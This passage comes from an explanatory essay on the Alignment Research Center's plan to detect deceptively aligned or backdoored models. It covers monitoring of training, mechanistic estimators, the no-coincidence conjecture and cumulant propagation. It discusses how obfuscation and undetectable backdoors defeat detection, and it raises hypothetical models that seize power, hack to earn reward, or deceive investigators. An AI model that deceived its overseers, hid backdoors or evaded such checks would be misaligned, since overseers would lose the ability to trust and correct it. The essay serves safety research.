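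Filan doubted that anyone could define "the same kind of reasoning" well enough for the second case. He imagined an AI that runs an army and has to reason about a mutiny for the first time. A definition broad enough to count this reasoning as normal might also cover a model that has always been waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called the objection extremely valid.

Christiano and colleagues then proved that obfuscation can defeat run-time detection as well. The Alignment Research Center drew four conclusions from its results and earlier ones:

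1. Under worst-case assumptions, no feasible computation can determine whether a given model is deceptively aligned.
2. In practice, regularisation may make it possible to recognise the inputs on which such a model defects, or to change the model so that it isn't deceptive. This depends on the kind of regularisation.
3. Under worst-case assumptions, recognising those inputs is computationally infeasible too.
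4. Information about how the model was trained could perhaps make recognising them feasible, even under worst-case assumptions.

The negative conclusions hold for deceptive alignment only by analogy, and ARC doubts that the second would carry over from its game to deceptive models. No theorem supports the fourth conclusion, but ARC has since built its main plan around it.

### Watching structure form

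The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan as it stood by June 2026, though its author speaks only for himself. The plan has four steps:

1. Monitor training and detect new structure as it enters the model's weights.
2. Turn each piece of structure into "advice" for a mechanistic estimator, a program that estimates the model's behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen outputs resemble seen ones.
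3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs that the model will receive, and use it to estimate something like the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to bring this estimate down.

Unlike a test, the estimate wouldn't require anyone to find an input that causes a catastrophe. Hubinger wanted something close to this from his overseer in 2019, but a mathematical procedure now replaces the overseer's judgement.

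ARC starts with training because of indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. If someone could obfuscate a model's weights this way, "standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case", according to the post. ARC's answer is to record each structure as training adds it. The post presents this as necessary for tools that can withstand an adversary, but not as sufficient.

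For example, suppose a model learns that a certain chemical makes refrigerators work better and also damages the ozone layer. An overseer with only the finished weights might never extract the fact about ozone. If that fact entered the advice when the model learned it, the estimator could account for it when the model recommended the chemical. In principle, the overseer would then know everything relevant that the model knows.

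Watching training may also let ARC replace a worst-case problem with an average-case one. Its estimators are meant to be accurate on average over random networks of a given design, but a trained network is far from random. The post suggests describing it as a typical product of some other process. AlphaZero, a network that plays board games, had no training set, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely specify it. Weights that would be extraordinary in a random network might be typical of that procedure. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and the post says that continued failure to find good simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

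The plan also treats only the model as an adversary. Gradient descent may have shaped the weights to fool the developer, so she can't trust a sample of the model's outputs. She can still learn about her users' questions by sampling, because nothing has shaped them to fool her. The post makes an exception for poisoned data.

Watching a model's training works better against deceptive alignment than against a saboteur like Snoogle. In the Random Fourier Features backdoor, the secret pattern is in the random numbers before the first training step, so someone who watched only the training might see nothing suspicious. A bank that receives a finished classifier cannot watch the training.

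Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". According to the post, nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and its author can't say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Working detectors exist for behaviour that researchers have planted. One scored 0.95 at flagging the untruthful answers of the "quirky" models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a high score on planted examples doesn't define "the same mechanism", and without a definition ARC can't prove that any detector works in general.

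### Christiano's bet

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that for the next six months he will mainly work on advancing its research on explaining neural networks. He wants to use explanations of a model's behaviour in training to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then to train on those predictions. Jacob Hilton still leads research as a vice-president, and Christiano expects the organisation to grow quickly.

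He presents the work as a backup plan. He puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

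Success would still leave part of the 2021 problem unsolved. A reader asked how an explanation would expose a chess program that sometimes chose to play badly. Christiano replied that the system would never report that the program "isn't trying", but would lower its estimate of the program's chance of winning. To catch an attempt to seize power, one could ask for the probability that an investigation of the incident would find something horribly wrong. A model that could deceive the investigators would escape detection, much like the photograph in front of the camera. Christiano suggested asking instead about an imaginary, much larger investigation after all the AI systems had been shut down, but he conceded that this is "still far from bulletproof".

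### Other standards

Theorists who study debate, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, have also narrowed the guarantees they aim for. In response to the problem of obfuscated arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted a guarantee about average rewards that covers only stable arguments. Unlike ARC's plan, their method doesn't require access to the model's weights or training record.

Other researchers ask for a reasoned case based on several kinds of evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The rationale might be that the systems are incapable of causing one, that control measures would stop them, that they are trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for them.

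Undetectable backdoors weaken some of these arguments more than others. A bank can't show from tests alone that Snoogle's classifier is trustworthy. Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a signature could unlock an ability that doesn't otherwise appear. An argument from control can still hold if it rests on the assumption that the model is hostile. For instance, the bank could cap every automated loan at £1,000 and limit how many it grants in a day. It would then know the most it could lose to a backdoor in a day, even without knowing whether there was one. Such limits are much harder to set for an AI agent that runs a company's computers.

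### Is the worst case the right target?

One criticism of the worst-case standard is that developers can survive many failures and learn from each, as aircraft designers learn from crashes, so a method that fixes the faults of real models is more useful than one that withstands every imaginable fault. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replies that the misaligned behaviour seen so far, although sometimes serious, belongs to the easy version of the problem. Christiano adds that watching methods fail may not reveal how to fix them. He sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into the company Hugging Face to earn reward and one that tries to take over a government; the second only has to be more capable.

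Another critic, commenting on Christiano's post, argues that analysing a model's weights can't settle whether an action serves someone's intentions, even if it fully explains the model's computation, because the answer depends on what she meant, whom else the action affects and what she would have said if asked. ARC's plan does need a definition of good behaviour from another source. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and favours an AI that leaves hard questions to the user's own later judgement. People who disagree about what a manager wanted from an employee can usually agree that he shouldn't have burned down the office, so the criticism has less force against the narrower goal of avoiding catastrophe.

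Christiano thinks most alignment researchers should work on understanding current methods scientifically, with only a little effort going to fundamentally new ones. He considers it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI systems will take over anyway because developers apply those methods badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

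## Can a model's rare failures be predicted from its weights?

ARC's plan assumes that when a network does something too surprising to be luck, its structure contains a reason that a program could use. ARC has stated parts of this assumption precisely and built programs that predict the average output of networks with random weights, but nobody has yet done the same for a fully trained network.

### Heuristic arguments

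Mathematicians often believe statements they can't prove. Timothy Gowers explains this with a "no-coincidence principle", the idea that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that each digit appears 10 per cent of the time in the long run. But if 3 appeared 11 per cent of the time, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

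A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6. If the two properties were unrelated, 1/24 of whole numbers would be divisible by both. That estimate is too low because multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Half of whole numbers are even, and of those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so the revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is the true fraction.

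The remark about even numbers corrects the estimate without proving it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to supply similar remarks, which it calls advice, about neural networks. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the advice could be as long as the network and just as hard for a human to understand, because only a program has to use it.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

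In 2023, ARC turned Gowers's principle into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit does too. A circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

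- For every C that has property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of π is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

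(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a one in 1,024 chance, so we expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of no hits is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Even this probability isn't small enough to rule out luck, because there are so many circuits. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. For n = 10, there are about 10^7,800 ways to choose the gates and wires, so some would have property P by luck. But as n grows, the probability shrinks much faster than the number of circuits increases. For n = 20, the probability is about 10^−455,000 and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one to have property P by luck.

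Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns n zeros at the end of its input into n ones. Its structure explains the coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that short advice can describe.

This advice can be weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Then only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit, so about 37 per cent of such circuits have property P. The verifier has to accept all of those, but its only evidence may be that the first n bits don't change. In that case, it would also wrongly accept the other 63 per cent. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are rare among random ones.

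An earlier version used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output was always 1. This didn't work because a verifier could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Many deep random circuits of this kind also give the same output for every input, so the coincidence wasn't surprising.

### How strong is the conjecture?

One input is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, but showing that no such input exists is much harder. To see how hard, take any circuit D that reads n bits and outputs one bit. Build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves them all unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, which means that D is unsatisfiable. (The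 post's footnote has "satisfiable" here by mistake.)

If a verifier could be made to accept every circuit with property P and no others, every unsatisfiable circuit would have a short, checkable proof that it is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP. This would mean that whenever the "yes" answers to a type of question have short proofs, the "no" answers do too, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC's conjecture is weaker because it allows the verifier to wrongly accept some circuits.

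*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, applies the 99 per cent condition only to circuits that lack property P. It proves that the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. This might seem to bring the conjecture uncomfortably close to NP = coNP. Hilton replied that a strengthened version still seemed plausible to him if the resources used by the verifier could grow exponentially as the permitted error shrank.

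No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have been published. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can completely rule out that some enormous circuit has property P by chance. Informal notes by awestover, *refuting NCP*, suggest that the principle should hold for many roughly compressible systems but not in general.

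Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. They first needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Very wide networks have this property if their activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, but the more common ReLU doesn't, and a ReLU network's outputs on different inputs become more alike with each layer.

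In their version, the coincidence is that a network with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs never makes all its outputs negative. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks will have this property, because each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all n outputs negative. The verifier can't accept all of those networks and still reject 99 per cent of random ones. Using only n/2 outputs would fix this.

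Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They argue that if ARC's conjecture is false, unexplainable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. This argument seems too strong, since one contrived family of circuits would refute the conjecture, and training might never produce anything similar. ARC says that a refutation might nevertheless make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction.

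### Advice that exists but nobody can find

The conjecture can be true even if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, because it claims only that the advice exists. Suppose someone writes a program that has property P for an obvious reason and then obfuscates it. The original program and the random numbers used by the obfuscator could serve as the advice. The verifier could rerun the obfuscator, check that it produces the same circuit, and examine the original program. Whoever obfuscated the program would already have this advice, but someone with only the finished circuit might never find it.

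The conjecture could therefore be true and still not help a bank that has only Snoogle's finished classifier. ARC also needs a practical way to find the advice, which it hopes to do by watching the model train.

### Doing at least as well as sampling

ARC's matching sampling principle sets a standard for how useful the advice should be. The usual way to estimate a model's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC believes that, with the right advice, a mechanistic estimator could be at least as accurate as this sampling for the same amount of computation.

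Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find a case. If someone can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸.

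Let M(c, x) be the model's output, where c is a context, such as a particular question about the model, and x is a random input. The estimator G receives the model's weights, the context and a piece of advice no longer than about the length of the weights. It may use about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the model, and its error must satisfy

E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

E means average and Var means variance. The right-hand side is the average squared error from testing 1/ε² random inputs. With ε = 0.01, G gets as much time as 10,000 runs take and must do at least as well as 10,000 samples. The formula averages over contexts because otherwise the advice could contain the answer.

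The estimator must also be mechanistic, so it can't treat the outputs it has seen as representative. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with the Liouville function, which is +1 if an integer has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the function's average over the integers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose we check only the numbers from 1 to 8. The function is +1 for 1, 4 and 6, and −1 for the other five, so the values add up to −2. If we treated these eight numbers as representative, we would estimate the average as −2/8, or −0.25. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the values are independent, so it counts every unchecked value as zero and estimates −2/2³⁰, or about −0.000000002.

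The second estimate is much better here, but it depends on the unproven assumption that the values are unrelated. ARC claims that if such an assumption is wrong, there is a reason that could be given as advice.

Advice can also help an estimator choose which inputs to check. If the advice identifies the only 10 of a circuit's 100 input bits that affect its output, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and calculate exactly how often the circuit outputs 1. Testing 1,024 random inputs instead would typically leave an error of about 1.6 percentage points if the circuit outputs 1 about half the time.

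Useful advice might exist but be impossible to find, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle. According to this version, every training procedure has a counterpart that builds the advice from the same random choices in about the same time. Running both would at most roughly double a developer's training costs, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Cumulant propagation

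ARC's best-developed estimator works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any inputs.

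Their method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. The method works as follows:

1. Start with Gaussian inputs, whose cumulants are known exactly.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
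3. At each activation function, use a polynomial approximation to estimate the new cumulants, keeping only those up to some order K.
4. At the end, read off the mean of each output.

Suppose a small network has two independent Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden unit computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another computes 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Each result has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so its average after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If the network outputs twice the first unit minus the second, its average output is also about 0.4. Estimating that average from a hundred random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.13. In deeper networks, the inputs to later ReLUs are no longer Gaussian, so higher-order cumulants start to matter.

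Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently high accuracy, the method needs fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width n. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. It averages over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on every network.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of operations, and with four layers by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. They conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8 for K = 3. The current program also spends most of its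 running time on work that accounts for a small share of the operations.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so the average output became the probability of passing the test. Sampling could run the network 5,695 times with the same number of operations, so it does worse than always guessing zero once the event is rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's relative error stayed below 30 per cent for events as rare as about one in 570,000. It beat every other method tested until the events were about as rare as one in 57 million.

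This is the strongest evidence so far that a program can estimate the probability of a rare failure from the weights alone. The Alignment Research Center offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators for random MLPs (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

### From random networks to trained ones

Random weights contain no structure that needs advice, so these results don't test whether ARC can find and use it. After training, high-order cumulants may matter most, and an estimator that drops them could be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, and they suggest the estimator may have become less accurate as the weights stopped being random.

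In 2025, ARC was working on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the output weights. The advice would describe the network's function as a polynomial, and ARC believed it could learn this description during training. It hadn't yet found an efficient way to turn the description into an estimate for every such network.

Even a working estimator would need a description of the model's inputs. Wu and colleagues used Gaussian inputs, but nobody can write down a formula for what people ask a chatbot. ARC plans to learn about those inputs by sampling. For example, if they were Gaussian with an unknown mean, the developer could estimate the mean from real inputs and use it to calculate the model's average output. ARC has spent little time on harder cases.

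The estimate also applies only to the distribution in that description. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures can become much more common when the inputs change. An accurate estimate would help a developer reduce the risk in advance, but it would help much less against Snoogle, because Snoogle's customers don't submit random applications.

### Can everything be explained?

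The Alignment Research Center has publicised a series of posts by David Matolcsi about obstacles to its plan. Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, puts the chance that the ambitious plan will work at about zero. He doubts even the no-coincidence principle. For example, mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of +1s and −1s, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple heuristic argument for it.

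Matolcsi's main objection is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data, and its weights contain no explanation of the 2008 election. ARC would have to accept this pattern as a brute fact about the data. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it would miss a deceptive model that behaved well only in training. He saw no principled way to separate the two cases.

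He also worried that the search for explanations would waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program that looked for the best explanation might use up its computing budget trying to rediscover Newton's theory and never reach anything dangerous. ARC's tools would also have missed most of the training if a developer started from a model it had trained years earlier.

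In 2026, ARC replied that it now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For example, an estimator should be able to work out from a chess program how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing the games. The advice would describe the structure the program had learned, and the estimator could work out unimportant details by running for longer. ARC therefore no longer thinks it has to decide in advance which parts of the model deserve an explanation.

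ARC would allow brute facts only about the data, and would prefer the simplest ones, such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts shouldn't include it as one. This answer is reasonable in principle, but ARC hasn't tested it on a trained language model.

Another former critic, who spent about three months at ARC, has become more favourable. They had thought ARC was trying to merge two unrelated subjects, logic and statistics, but now accept that explaining a circuit can require both. Suppose one part of a circuit outputs 0 as long as a certain theorem is true, while another part scrambles its input so thoroughly that its output looks random. Explaining the first part requires a proof, and explaining the second requires a probability estimate. The critic still expects any fully general version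 of the plan to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour. They would rather see ARC study particular systems in detail.

ARC's new position is more ambitious than the one Matolcsi criticised, but easier to test. Everything about a network that plays chess against a known opponent is a matter of computation, so if ARC can't explain such a network, it can't blame brute facts about the data.
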